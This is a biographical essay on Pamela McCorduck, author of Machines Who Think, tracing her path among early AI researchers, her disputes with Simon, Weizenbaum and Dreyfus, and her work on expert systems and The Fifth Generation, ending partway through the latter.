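# Pamela McCorduck: her life and her books on artificial intelligence

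## From English student to assistant among AI researchers, 1940–1973

Pamela McCorduck (1940–2021) was an English graduate and novelist who wrote *Machines Who Think* (1979), the first modern history of artificial intelligence (AI). She knew most of the field's founders, some of them as close friends, and she wrote about them for general readers. In *Pamela McCorduck's Contributions to the Birth of AI Continued Through Her Generosity*, an obituary from Carnegie Mellon University (Aupperlee, 2021), the speech-recognition pioneer Raj Reddy said that many people first learned about AI from her books, and that she influenced what they thought of the field while it was still developing.

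Nearly everything about McCorduck's early years comes from her own memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), which she published at 78. She kept journals for much of her life and told stories well, and some of the stories below have no other source.

### Berkeley, 1959–1961

McCorduck was born in Liverpool on October 27, 1940, during a German air raid. Her family emigrated to the United States in 1946 and settled in California when she was seven. She finished high school at fifteen, according to WIAReport's *In Memoriam*, and went to the University of California, Berkeley. There she seriously considered majoring in anthropology or paleontology, until someone asked her what her husband and children would do while she was away on digs. She had neither a husband nor children, but she stayed with English.

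McCorduck paid her way by typing. From the summer of 1959 she spent weekday afternoons in the basement of South Hall, typing course outlines, exams and, one summer, an entire accounting textbook for the School of Business. She kept seeing the name Herbert A. Simon in the reading lists for different courses, and decided that business must be a very thin subject if one man had a hand in so many of its textbooks. Simon and Allen Newell taught in the business school of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, later Carnegie Mellon University. With the programmer J. C. Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic and is generally credited as the first working AI program. Students who wanted to work with them on thinking machines therefore took their doctorates in the business school. Two of those students, Julian Feldman and Edward Feigenbaum,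 then found jobs in Berkeley's business school, Feldman in 1959 and Feigenbaum a year later, which brought AI research to the building where McCorduck worked.

In the autumn of 1960 the English novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a chemist and physicist, was visiting Berkeley's English department. He gave a version of the lecture on the Two Cultures that he had delivered at Cambridge the year before. The two cultures were the humanities and the sciences, which he believed no longer understood each other. Snow argued that humanists reserved the word "intellectual" for themselves, while scientists thought humanists were vain about their own ignorance. He admitted that he was exaggerating, but only slightly. As a test, he asked whether his listeners could describe the second law of thermodynamics, which holds that disorder in a closed system tends to increase. A day later the teacher of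 McCorduck's Virginia Woolf seminar admitted to not knowing the first law either.

The lecture electrified her, and its description fit her. She knew no science students, and she had assumed that a philosophy course on British empiricism must be about the British Empire. Within weeks she first encountered AI. In her memoir, she presents the two events together as the start of her life's work, though she acknowledged that she connected them only in retrospect.

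The meeting came about because Feigenbaum offered her a job on a book that he and Feldman were preparing. She accepted, then asked what the book was about. Some short biographies give 1960 as the year of her degree, which would put the offer after her graduation. By her own account, she graduated in January 1961, planned to enter law school that September, and took the job to fill the months between. Her dates are more specific and fit together.

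### What "artificial intelligence" meant in 1960

Feigenbaum told her that AI was computers behaving in ways that people would call intelligent if a human did the same thing. McCorduck later described this as an operational definition, meaning that an observer judges the computer only by what it does, not by whether it thinks as people do. She also saw a problem with the definition, because what people recognize as intelligent depends on time and place. Nineteenth-century bookkeepers did work that required intelligence, yet machines took it over with little concern about a rival mind. Feigenbaum later added that a program doing such work must be able to explain its line of reasoning to a person's satisfaction.

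At the time the idea struck her as ludicrous. The computers she knew sat in another campus basement. She carried stacks of punch cards to them, under stern orders not to drop or shuffle the cards, and came back a day later for the printout. To her, intelligence was what the English and classics departments cared about. The field had been called artificial intelligence for only four years, since John McCarthy, then a young mathematician, chose the name for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. It had no textbook, and Feigenbaum and Feldman meant to supply one.

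### *Computers and Thought*

The book was a collection of existing papers scattered through engineering proceedings, an IBM journal, a German volume on learning machines and the philosophy journal *Mind*, which had published Alan Turing's essay on whether machines can think. McCorduck tracked them down in the small science and engineering libraries on the north side of campus, far from the main library where she had studied. Then she cut, pasted and typed, mostly in the evenings. As editors, Feigenbaum and Feldman decided what went in and wrote the introduction and the short passages that set each paper in context. In a note that follows McCorduck (2020), *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, an excerpt from the memoir, editors at the Computer History Museum described her task as typing a textbook manuscript, which leaves out her work finding and assembling the papers.

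They chose papers chiefly for "results, not speculation", so a paper had to report something a program had done. The programs in the book played chess and checkers passably, proved theorems, solved integration problems from freshman calculus, recognized simple patterns and answered questions within narrow limits of topic and grammar. Others imitated human thinking as psychologists then understood it.

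The editors also took a side in a division that would run throughout the field's history. Most of the work they admired belonged to what people now call symbolic AI, in which a machine reasons by applying explicit rules to symbols. The programmer writes the rules, and each symbol stands for something, such as a chess piece or a proposition. The rival approach, which Feigenbaum and Feldman called neural cybernetics, started with a network of simple, roughly brain-like units and left it to learn from scratch. It is the ancestor of today's neural networks.

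They gave two reasons for preferring cognitive models, their term for programs with built-in knowledge of how to process information. First, they argued, getting a machine to perform intelligently was hard enough without starting from the cell, so programmers should put in as much as anyone understood. Second, cognitive models had produced results, while those of neural cybernetics were "barely discernible". The first reason was a debatable judgment about research strategy, but the second depended on the results available around 1960, and these later changed. By the time McCorduck wrote her memoir, applications of machine learning were everywhere and symbolic ones were few. But she had learned the subject from people on the symbolic side, and she went on to chronicle their field.

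Simon was consulting editor for Prentice-Hall's computing series, the obvious place for the book, but by McCorduck's account he told the firm that it wouldn't sell and that they should turn it down. McGraw-Hill published it instead, in 1963. Simon laughed at himself for years over this misjudgment, she recalled. The book was reprinted as late as 1995, according to Stanford University's list of Feigenbaum's publications.

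The people in AI kept her interested in it. As a literature student she had grown tired of the pessimism of postwar writing, and the young men in the computing offices were openly hopeful about the future, as she secretly was. She came to call them the "artificial intelligentsia", a once derisive name for AI researchers that she put in the subtitle of her memoir because it amused her. According to the description of the memoir's web edition, *This Could Be Important (Mobile)*, she could not judge whether AI was sound science, but she felt sure that its practitioners were among the most intelligent people she had ever met.

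### Stanford and the Doctor terminal

McCorduck never went to law school. She worked unhappily in her family's business until 1965, when Feigenbaum telephoned and asked her to be his assistant at Stanford University, where he had joined one of the first computer science departments. Aupperlee dated her first encounters with computer scientists to Stanford, but they happened about five years earlier.

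Feigenbaum also ran the computation center that served the whole campus. One of McCorduck's first assignments was to interview professors across the university about how they used the computers and write up their answers, which was good practice for a future historian. She took minutes while computer manufacturers competed for Stanford's business, and then watched IBM's salesmen apologize, with some swagger, for a machine that failed to arrive. Feigenbaum's visitors had to pass through her office, and she learned from the people waiting there. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, gave her a quick course in mass spectroscopy. He and Feigenbaum were then starting Dendral, a program she recognized as a turning point only ten years later.

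The event McCorduck remembered best from Stanford took place on a sunny day in 1965. Andrei Yershov, an eminent Soviet computer scientist, was visiting, and someone asked her to show him around. He wanted to see Doctor, an early conversation program that played a psychotherapist. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby ran the Doctor project. The programmer Joseph Weizenbaum would later accuse Colby of copying it from ELIZA, a program Weizenbaum had written. Doctor ran on a computer a few miles away, but graduate students had rigged a connection to a teletype on the second floor of Polya Hall. The teletype had a keyboard but no screen, and it printed both sides of a conversation on a roll of paper.

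Yershov sat down, with McCorduck and the students standing around him. The program greeted him, asked for his name and, after some pleasantries, asked what had brought him there. He typed that it was nothing much, and that he was feeling a bit tired. It asked why he thought he was feeling a bit tired. He answered that he had been traveling and was a long way from home. The program then told him to talk about his family, and he typed out his worries about his wife and children and about his emotional and geographical distance from them. He knew that he was typing to a computer, and he seemed to have forgotten the people looking over his shoulder, who were embarrassed and could not stop watching.

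McCorduck had by then been around AI for five years and had found it interesting, even amusing. What she saw now touched her in a way that chess and theorem-proving had not. She concluded that she had watched a connection between two minds, "one human, one —Other", and she wrote that she went on thinking about it for the rest of her life. She also wondered what a less sophisticated person would do if even a computer scientist could open up to a machine like this.

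The second thought follows from what she saw, but the first goes well beyond it. In the exchange as she reports it, the program turns Yershov's own words into a question and then produces a prompt that would suit almost any traveler. Yershov's mind alone is enough to explain what happened next. The episode is good evidence of how readily people confide in a machine that asks about them, but little evidence either way about whether the machine was thinking. McCorduck found the dispute over whether machines "really" think tiresome, and pointed out that birds and airplanes both fly.

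McCorduck may also have misremembered the dialogue. It appears in her 2019 memoir, and the Computer History Museum's retelling follows hers, so it doesn't independently confirm it. The memoir also has a small inconsistency, placing Doctor at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1965 when, by her own account elsewhere, McCarthy started the lab in 1966. None of this gives any reason to doubt that Yershov sat at the terminal and said more than he meant to, but the exact lines are less certain.

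Stanford changed how she argued as well as what she thought about. She once told Feigenbaum that she had always approached questions by feeling and was now starting to reason them through. He laughed and welcomed her to analytic thinking.

### New York, two novels and Pittsburgh

She had been taking evening writing classes in San Francisco and did not want to remain an assistant. She applied to be the computation center's technical writer, but another candidate got the job. Her first marriage was ending. In 1966 she left Stanford for New York, where she had a job waiting, and began studying part-time in the writing program at Columbia University's School of the Arts. A fellowship let her go full-time in the autumn of 1968. The program required a complementary course of study, and she designed one on human factors in computing, confident that nobody at the school knew what she meant.

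Her teachers included the American novelist Hortense Calisher, who remained a friend for the next forty years, and the British writer V. S. Pritchett. Pritchett gave McCorduck's first novel to his agent, who placed it with Michael Joseph in London. In an interview for Columbia University School of the Arts' *Alumni Spotlight* (2014), McCorduck said those two years turned her from a hopeful amateur into a professional.

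WIAReport and New York State Literary Tree's *Pamela McCorduck* are almost certainly wrong that her master's degree from Columbia was in English literature. She studied in a writing program within an arts school and described her first novel as her nominal master's thesis, which points to a Master of Fine Arts. The school's alumni page lists her in the class of 1970 but doesn't name the degree. *McCorduck, Pamela, 1940-*, in the archival directory SNAC, lists a manuscript of hers at Columbia's libraries called *Relations*, which is very probably the thesis. SNAC's *Relations. 1970* gives its length as 290 pages.

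The manuscript also helps to date the published novel, *Familiar Relations*, about a Liverpool family, to 1971. New York State Literary Tree wrongly gives 1963, five years before she became a full-time writing student. The same publisher released *Working to the End* in 1972. Its heroine is a scientist in the world of large, heavily funded research projects of the 1960s, so McCorduck was writing fiction about scientists before she wrote any history of them.

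In December 1969 she married Joseph Traub, a computer scientist at Bell Labs whom she had met at Stanford. They toured universities together the following spring, and she heard again and again that no university would hire a married couple, even in unrelated subjects. Traub chose the University of Washington in Seattle, and she taught English at Seattle Community College, where many of her students had just come back from Vietnam. A year later Carnegie Mellon offered him the chair of its computer science department, and in the summer of 1971 they moved to Pittsburgh.

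McCorduck taught at the University of Pittsburgh, though *The Artificial Intelligence Historian* (2021), a tribute by someone who knew her through Traub, says she taught English at Carnegie Mellon. She named the head of her department at Pittsburgh, Robert Whitman, and remembered his joke about the 42-story Gothic tower they worked in. Aupperlee also placed her at the University of Pittsburgh, even though he was writing for Carnegie Mellon, which had every reason to claim her. WIAReport agrees, but it repeats phrases from Aupperlee's obituary and gets her husband's name wrong, calling him Robert, so it adds little evidence.

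The confusion is understandable, because she spent much of her free time at Carnegie Mellon. She disliked Pittsburgh, with its slag heaps and dying mills, and knew nobody in her first winter. She found Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists the best company in town. At the party that welcomed the Traubs, she was too starstruck to speak to Simon, whose name she had typed so often. Newell frightened her slightly less, and she already knew Reddy from his student days at Stanford. She sometimes misjudged the technology. One evening Alan Kay, visiting from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, described a computer that a person could carry under one arm with a bag of groceries in the other, and she thought him dear but absurd. By the summer of 1973 she had finished a third novel, *Three Rivers*, about television news in Pittsburgh, and was looking for something else to write.

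## Writing Machines Who Think, 1973–1979

Traub was invited to spend the summer of 1973 at Stanford, and McCorduck went with him. Feigenbaum told her that McCarthy, who had learned to fly, had made an emergency landing in a remote part of Alaska, where rescuers found him only by chance. She thought the AI people might make a good novel. Then one afternoon she wondered why it had to be a novel. She could interview the founders and combine the interviews into a history of AI told by the people who were making it. She expected this to be easy, but it took six years.

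She tried the idea on Traub on July 4 and on Feigenbaum five days later. Feigenbaum advised her to limit the technical analysis and to trace the genealogy of the ideas and the personalities behind them. He also arranged a lunch with McCarthy, who thought it was too soon for a history because the major ideas had not yet emerged. McCarthy suggested a mathematical subject instead, and she told him she wasn't a woman in search of a project. Feigenbaum left them alone, and they talked for nearly four hours before McCarthy shrugged and agreed to cooperate.

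McCarthy had a point. McCorduck finished her manuscript nine years before Geoffrey Hinton showed how to train neural networks with several layers, the approach behind most of today's AI. But waiting also meant losing witnesses. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a sponsor of the Dartmouth workshop, talked to McCorduck in the 1970s and later developed Alzheimer's disease. The professional historians did wait, and many years later McCorduck asked a historian of science why none of them had been around at the start. The historian answered, a little embarrassed, that they hadn't been sure AI would turn out to be important.

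### Money and a publisher

She needed money to travel and to have the tapes transcribed. The Office of Naval Research found the project interesting and promised to think about it. The National Science Foundation objected that she was a writer and not a trained historian of science. The National Endowment for the Humanities had a program for work that combined the sciences and the humanities, which fit her book exactly, but it turned her down at once.

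Then money arrived from someone at MIT who wished to remain anonymous. McCorduck learned only after publication that the donor was Ed Fredkin, whom she had interviewed and whose private foundation supported oddball projects. Some short biographies wrongly credit Carnegie Mellon with funding the book, perhaps because McCorduck at first suspected that Newell or Reddy, who both worked there, had found the money. Both denied it.

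Finding a publisher was harder. Her agent sent out a proposal in 1974, but hardly anyone in New York publishing knew what artificial intelligence was. "We've already published a book on computers," one editor replied. She changed agents, but the rejections kept coming, so Traub offered to intercept the letters to let her go on writing. After more than thirty rejections, he made a couple of phone calls that put her agent in touch with W. H. Freeman, the book-publishing arm of *Scientific American*. She signed the contract on May 22, 1977, while recovering from surgery for a tumor that proved benign. The scare had made her determined to finish the book and leave Pittsburgh.

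She delivered the manuscript that Christmas. An anonymous reader then shook her editor's confidence in it, and she and the editor argued over changes for months. In *A Turning Point*, the memoir chapter about this period, she writes that the reader criticized her for relying on personal reaction and opinion, but based that criticism on personal reaction and opinion too. The subtitle did describe the book as *A Personal Inquiry into the History and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence*. The book went to press in July 1978, and she received the first bound copy on August 27, 1979.

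### An ancient wish

*Machines Who Think* mainly argues that the urge to create intelligence outside the human skull is very old and found in many cultures, and that AI was at last beginning to fulfill it. Aupperlee quoted the book's best-known line, which traces AI to "the ancient wish to forge the gods."

McCorduck also argued that people had always taken one of two attitudes toward such creations, which she called Hellenic and Hebraic. She took the names from Matthew Arnold's *Culture and Anarchy*, which she had read as a freshman, but for years she forgot that she had borrowed them.

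In the Hellenic view, thinking machines are a delight. McCorduck's main example is Hephaestus, the lame smith of the Greek gods. In the *Iliad*, he has golden attendants who can think and speak, and who hold him up as he walks. He also builds wheeled tripods that roll to the gods' banquets and home again. Nobody on Olympus worries about these machines, which are useful, and Hephaestus is admired for making them.

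The Hebraic view is one of fear, with a sense of sacrilege that McCorduck traced to the commandment against graven images. Her example was the Golem, a man of clay whom a rabbi in Prague brings to life to protect the city's Jews. The Golem, named Joseph, spies on the gentiles for the rabbi. In popular versions of the legend, he runs out of control and the rabbi has to turn him back into clay. McCorduck placed the stories of Frankenstein's monster and the Sorcerer's Apprentice in the same tradition, in which creations escape their makers' control.

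The division is useful for sorting reactions to AI into two attitudes, but the labels fit the old stories badly. Hephaestus also made Pandora, who brought the Greeks trouble. The rabbi in the Golem story is a holy man, and his holiness lets him make the golem. Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* "The Modern Prometheus", after a figure from Greek myth. Either attitude can appear in any culture, so the terms work poorly as a history of two peoples.

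The larger claim has a similar weakness. Showing that people have long imagined artificial minds doesn't show that the founders of AI were acting on that wish, and several of them told her otherwise. Newell said that he and Simon owed nothing even to Charles Babbage or Alan Turing, because what they had to do was obvious. Shaw told her in June 1975 that he saw AI as a way past the limits of operations research, the mathematical study of how organizations should make decisions. The book barely mentions operations research. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2019, McCorduck herself doubted that the founders had wanted to forge gods. She said Newell and Simon wanted to simulate parts of human intelligence, and Marvin Minsky of MIT just thought it was a really cool thing to do. The old stories help to explain how the public received AI much more than why anyone built it.

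She was also less sure of the second claim than the book's title suggests. When she finished writing, she didn't know whether the researchers would succeed, and in the same interview she called her final chapter "very wishy washy".

### The argument over Dartmouth

One disagreement with Simon shows how she worked. It concerned the Logic Theorist, the theorem-proving program that he had written with Newell and Shaw.

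In the first interview for the book, Feigenbaum told her that Simon had walked into class in January 1956 and announced that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. When she repeated this to Simon, he laughed and asked, "Did I say that?" At that point Simon and Newell had a design but no running program, and Simon had tested the design by getting his family to act out its parts.

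The finished program looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. It used rules of thumb to pick promising lines of proof instead of trying every possible one, and it stored the theorems it had proved for use in later proofs. For one theorem it found a shorter proof than Whitehead and Russell's. In the summer of 1956, Newell and Simon took the program to Dartmouth, where everyone else had only ideas. McCarthy planned to describe their work himself at a larger meeting that September, but they objected, and after some hard bargaining Newell presented it.

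McCorduck and Simon disagreed about how much the others at Dartmouth had understood of what they were seeing. In September 1977 Simon sent her two pages of comments on her draft. He didn't think she had correctly described the impact of the Logic Theorist, or of the idea behind it, which was to describe thinking as information processing. On October 7 they discussed the disagreement by looking at an early version of "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", a survey that Minsky had begun after Dartmouth. If the idea had seemed important at the time, the early version should have reflected it. It apparently didn't, and Simon conceded the point.

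McCorduck then needed to explain why it hadn't, and she spent the next day rewriting the chapter. She reasoned that the idea had seemed relevant only to psychologists, because most people in AI wanted intelligent machines and saw no particular need for them to think as humans do. She telephoned Simon that evening to test this explanation on him, and learned that he had spent the day searching his own files on the same problem. She now wrote that Dartmouth heralded a great change in outlook, though few people there recognized it.

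This was good historical practice. She checked a participant's memory against a document from the period and, when they disagreed, trusted the document, even though the participant was a friend and the most eminent person she knew. But in the revised chapter she still assumed that Newell and Simon had brought the decisive idea to Dartmouth, and the argument was only about whether anyone had noticed. She also recorded with some satisfaction that her explanation sounded plausible even to Simon, who was not a neutral judge of it.

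### Writing about friends

McCorduck started out agnostic about AI, but by March 1975 she was writing in her journal, "I'm no longer a disinterested party." Simon stopped at her house for sherry almost every week, and her husband, Traub, ran the department where Simon and Newell did much of their work. By her own account, the Carnegie Mellon group agreed to help partly to keep her busy, so that she wouldn't pull Traub away from Pittsburgh. Newell, Simon and Minsky all read the manuscript before publication.

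She later defended this by saying that the three had read it only for technical content, but her own journal shows that their comments went further. The argument about Dartmouth was over historical importance and, in effect, credit. A few days after sending his first comments, Newell sent more, including remarks on how she came across in the book. Her better defense is that the three men complained about different things and she had to resist writing the book each of them wanted. She could hardly have favored Fredkin in return for money she didn't know he had donated, though she knew it came from someone at MIT.

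Her closeness to her subjects probably did more harm through what she left out, because an author who learns a field from its leading figures will tend to miss the people they don't talk about. Newell liked the published book better than any other on AI, but he told her that her neglect of linguistics and psychology "distorts things improperly". She later admitted that she had also left out Margaret Masterman, a British pioneer of computer work on language.

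But an outsider could not have got the material. Busy researchers gave her hours of their time and patiently answered elementary questions. Simon had kept nearly every document from 1956. She also heard other scientists' private scorn for AI, little of which they would have put in print. According to Aupperlee, she gave the transcripts and research materials to Carnegie Mellon's archives in 1978, before the book came out, and the collection includes cassettes of her interviews with Simon and Newell. Later historians can therefore compare what her subjects told her with what she printed.

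### Tenure and the first reviews

Friends had persuaded McCorduck to stay at the University of Pittsburgh through the tenure process. In the spring of 1978 her department recommended her, but only by two to one. McCorduck heard that some colleagues couldn't decide whether she was a novelist or a nonfiction writer, and that others thought the new book showed she had "sold out to the machines". Some dismissed Simon's letter of support as coming from one of her husband's business associates. She had also annoyed them in 1976 with an article in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, in which she argued that the humanities were demoralized because they still put humans at the center of the universe. A male colleague, who she later heard had helped lead the opposition, told her that the men who voted against her found her threatening.

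McCorduck writes in her memoir that when she was considered for tenure, the dean wrote that the university would rather wait and see how *Machines Who Think* was received. She left without waiting, and had already decided to leave Pittsburgh before the tenure process began. The memoir's publisher goes further, describing a tenure fight that she lost over the book. This account is McCorduck's own, and the reasons she gives for her opponents' position come from what she was told at the time.

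When the book came out, she feared it was too informal to be a scholarly history and too serious to sell. She was cheered up by a review in the March 1980 issue of *Scientific American*, in which the physicist Philip Morrison called the book delicious, witty and informed. The magazine was affiliated with the book's publisher, Freeman, which would normally be a reason to discount the praise, but her editor said that Morrison usually tried hard to avoid reviewing Freeman's books. McCarthy seems never to have liked the book. Asked years later why computer scientists didn't write their own histories, he replied that it wasn't their job and added that the existing ones weren't very good.

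### Weizenbaum, Colby and ELIZA

Her most serious quarrel over the book was with Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT programmer who wrote ELIZA, whom she had interviewed. They disagreed about AI and about Weizenbaum himself. Separately, Weizenbaum and the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby disputed who deserved credit for Doctor, the program Yershov had confided in at Stanford.

*Machines Who Think* describes how Weizenbaum came to write ELIZA. Feigenbaum introduced him to Colby, who hoped that computers would offer new insight into neurosis. Weizenbaum moved to MIT in 1963 and wrote a small question-answering program that relied on sleight of hand. He began to wonder whether simple rules could produce responses that seemed complex. He often drove to work with Victor Yngve, whose programming language COMIT matched patterns, and ELIZA came from applying pattern matching to English sentences. Weizenbaum told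 McCorduck that he gave the program the role of a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can appear ignorant without breaking the illusion of understanding. A patient asked about San Francisco's fishing fleet, for example, doesn't conclude that the doctor is stupid.

McCorduck wrote that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA to simulate, or caricature, a conversation between a therapist and a patient. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) disagrees and argues that Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research into how people and machines communicate. Shrager cites the title of Weizenbaum's 1966 paper and a recently discovered manuscript that Weizenbaum signed.

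The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because McCorduck's description fits Doctor well but ELIZA poorly. ELIZA was the general program, which took its language rules from a separate script, and Doctor was the script that made it act like a therapist.

Recent finds in Weizenbaum's archives help his case against Colby, because they show that he had a working program and a therapist script of his own. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team got his original code running again. The code had two early versions of the Doctor script attached. Using the script Weizenbaum published in 1966, the program reproduced his published conversation except in two places.

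But Colby had been involved from early on. In 1963 Weizenbaum published SLIP, the set of programming tools in which he later wrote ELIZA. In the acknowledgments, which Shrager quotes, he thanked Colby and Feigenbaum for their "continuing and generous advice and support" and explained that some of SLIP's features came from trying to build a tool for behavioral scientists. SLIP was also running on Stanford's computers. Weizenbaum and Colby could easily have discussed the idea of a computer therapist. Weizenbaum clearly wrote ELIZA, but how much of Stanford's Doctor he could rightly claim is still an open question. Answering it would require comparing the Stanford code with his.

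By the time McCorduck was finishing her book, Weizenbaum had become AI's best-known critic from inside computing. People's reactions to ELIZA had shocked him. According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, people wanted to talk to it in private, therapists suggested automating therapy, and people believed it had solved the problem of understanding language. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued for asking whether computers should do certain things, not just whether they could. A footnote in The New York Review of Books (1983) shows that W. H. Freeman also published this book, three years before McCorduck's.

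McCorduck thought Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* was badly argued and unfair. He portrayed AI researchers as narrow, but she knew them as people who read Proust in French and composed fugues. His suggestion that AI could help bring about another Holocaust especially offended her. She replied that the most repressive states of the day, China and the Soviet Union, managed with ballpoint pens and guns. Her examples show that tyrants don't need computers, but leave open whether computers would help them. In her memoir she granted that he had been right about companies and governments using AI to track people, though she blamed the humans and not the technology.

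In *Machines Who Think* she also criticized Weizenbaum personally, suggesting that he had turned to ethics because he could no longer do science. She based this on a remark passed on to her in confidence, that he admired one piece of AI work so much he would have given his right arm to have done it.

Weizenbaum called McCorduck from West Berlin on November 9, 1979, and talked for forty minutes at about three dollars a minute. By her account, he complained of misquotations and said that she had posed as neutral while writing as a partisan. As proof he pointed to the three men she had thanked for reading the manuscript. Above all, he wanted to know who had told her about his right arm. She refused to say, and he didn't answer when she asked whether the story was untrue.

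Weizenbaum was largely right that McCorduck was partisan, although she had admitted it in print. Her explanation of his motives was weak. An anonymous remark is poor evidence for why a man changed his mind, and his doubts about computers were older than her explanation allows. Shrager describes Weizenbaum's first paper, "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", published in 1962, about a program that played the board game gomoku. Weizenbaum was interested in how a simple strategy could keep up an illusion of spontaneity, so he was thinking about how machines fool people before he wrote ELIZA. Even if envy had driven him, that would not make his arguments wrong. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* takes his side, calling his book underrated and connecting its warning to people's emotional conversations with ChatGPT.

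### Hubert Dreyfus

Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had been attacking AI since the early 1960s and had published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* summarizes his main argument that people solve problems by relying on a background sense of what matters in a situation, rather than by searching through combinations of possibilities as programs like the Logic Theorist did.

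McCorduck met Dreyfus at a panel discussion in Berkeley in May 1976. She opened by recalling the nineteenth-century doctors and philosophers who had been certain that women could never think, and compared them with a philosopher who might now say the same of machines. The audience laughed and Dreyfus was furious. When she interviewed him that July, she found him likable. She asked why AI researchers made him so angry. He had apparently never considered the question, but he guessed that he was attacking in them what he most disliked in himself, an excess of rationality. He also admitted that some of his arguments were weak.

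She believed that *Machines Who Think* treated him respectfully, though she conceded that the truth often made him look foolish. In the book she recounted his loss to a computer at chess and complained that his derisiveness had "estranged anyone he might have enlightened". In the memoir she was harsher and called his contributions to the debate inconsequential.

Her own history suggests otherwise, since she wrote in it that the early emphasis on reasoning had misled AI researchers and that programs also needed a great deal of knowledge about the world. Dreyfus had been complaining for years about what reasoning by search left out. He would not have accepted her remedy, since he doubted that anyone could write this background down as facts and rules, but he had seen the problem early. When she asked to reuse her quotations from his book in the 2004 edition of hers, he refused and said he was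 thinking of suing her for defamation. She told him she would wait to hear from his lawyer, and the edition went to press without the quotations.

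## The Columbia years and the books of 1983 to 1996

McCorduck had hoped to settle in California, but in January 1979 Columbia University offered Traub a named professorship and the job of starting a computer science department. She agreed to move to New York, where she had been happy as a student and where the publishers were. They arrived that August and stayed, apart from a period in Princeton in the late 1980s. She taught science writing at Columbia, though some short biographies call it creative writing.

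At a party that December, humanities professors asked her whether AI would affect their subjects. She wasn't used to such questions from the English department in Pittsburgh. But when the chairman of Columbia's English department took her to lunch in 1984, he said his colleagues were hostile to computers. He mostly wanted to talk about his doctoral students, who were at a disadvantage because they couldn't use word processors.

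Two of McCorduck's book projects failed. She gave up a biography of Simon because she was too close to him, and later said that his rule against writing about his family was another reason. The other book was about computer graphics. Early in 1982, when she was complaining to Feigenbaum that its publisher was about to pull out, he told her that Japan was putting large sums into a new generation of computers for AI.

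### Expert systems and the knowledge principle

According to McCorduck, the Japanese had based their plans on Feigenbaum's own research into expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow problem. An expert system has a knowledge base of what the specialists know and an inference engine that applies it to a case. Mycin, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, used rules roughly like this one: if a bacterium is rod-shaped, gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test) and grows without oxygen, then it is probably *Bacteroides*. The program looked for rules that would identify the organism, then checked their conditions by using other rules or asking the doctor. It could also explain its advice by listing the rules it had used.

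Programmers could add or correct a rule without rewriting the inference engine. Getting the rules from specialists was harder. Penny Nii, Feigenbaum's colleague and wife, pioneered what became known as knowledge engineering, the job of interviewing specialists and turning their answers into code. Specialists often couldn't say exactly what they knew. When they watched the program go wrong, they would remember a step they had forgotten to mention, and the interviews would start again.

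The first of these programs was Dendral, which Feigenbaum and Lederberg began in 1965. Lederberg was working on a probe to look for life on Mars, and there would be no chemist on board to interpret the data from its mass spectrometer. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and measures their masses, and a chemist uses those masses to work out the original molecule. Dendral used what organic chemists knew to rule out most of the possible molecules, then tested the rest against the data. Chemists came to rely on it in their own work.

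Until then, AI researchers had put most of their effort into reasoning. Newell and Simon had written the General Problem Solver, which was meant to work on any kind of problem and mostly failed. Feigenbaum concluded from Dendral that intelligence comes mainly from specific knowledge instead, and that with the right knowledge even a simple method of inference will do. He called this the knowledge principle. In the early 1970s he went to Carnegie Mellon and told his audience, which included his old teachers Newell and Simon, to stop fooling around with toy problems.

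McCorduck thought Dendral had proved two thousand years of philosophy wrong. This was a broad conclusion to draw from a program that interpreted mass spectra, and she attributed its success partly to the narrowness of the problem. Mycin often outperformed Stanford's specialists, but doctors couldn't use it on the job because it was too hard to connect to their computer networks.

### *The Fifth Generation*

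McCorduck's new agent, John Brockman, sent her proposal for a book on the Japanese project to sixteen publishers and held an auction on March 31, 1982, which Addison-Wesley won. She noticed that several of the bidders had turned down *Machines Who Think*. Feigenbaum supplied the big ideas and his knowledge of Japan, while McCorduck asked awkward questions and did most of the writing.

That summer she went to Tokyo with Feigenbaum and Nii. The project's headquarters, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), was on the twenty-first floor of an ordinary office tower. Forty researchers sat at long tables, with a couple of Apple IIs and a few larger machines in one corner. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, had insisted that everyone but himself be under thirty-five. Among the participating companies, NEC was determined to make the project succeed, but people at Hitachi said the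 Ministry of International Trade and Industry had made them join. In her memoir McCorduck says the project seemed "terribly fragile" to her, though the book about the project was much more confident.

It described a plan Japan had announced in October 1981. As Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote in *The fifth generation* (1984), an extract in the magazine *Creative Computing*, the government would provide about $450 million over ten years, and industry would match or perhaps double it. ICOT opened in April 1982, with researchers on loan from eight electronics firms and two national laboratories. By the 1990s they were to produce computers that could converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, learn, and draw conclusions. The researchers planned to use logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. They also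 planned to build machines that could carry out many of these inferences at once.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought the plan mattered because the source of wealth was changing. Nations had grown rich from land, labor and capital, but their wealth would in future depend on information, knowledge and intelligence. They borrowed much of this argument from the sociologist Daniel Bell, who had described a "postindustrial society" organized around theoretical knowledge. Nearly 40 percent of American workers had worked to feed the country in 1900, but by the time they wrote, 3 percent were enough. Labor economists expected factory work to shrink in the same way, from 25 percent of the workforce to 4 or 5 percent within fifty years. Most people would then work in services or with information, and a country that greatly increased their output would gain an advantage in every industry, even fishing.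 Japan had good reason to try this first, since it had 110 million people, little farmland and no natural resources, and it would package and sell knowledge as other countries sold oil.

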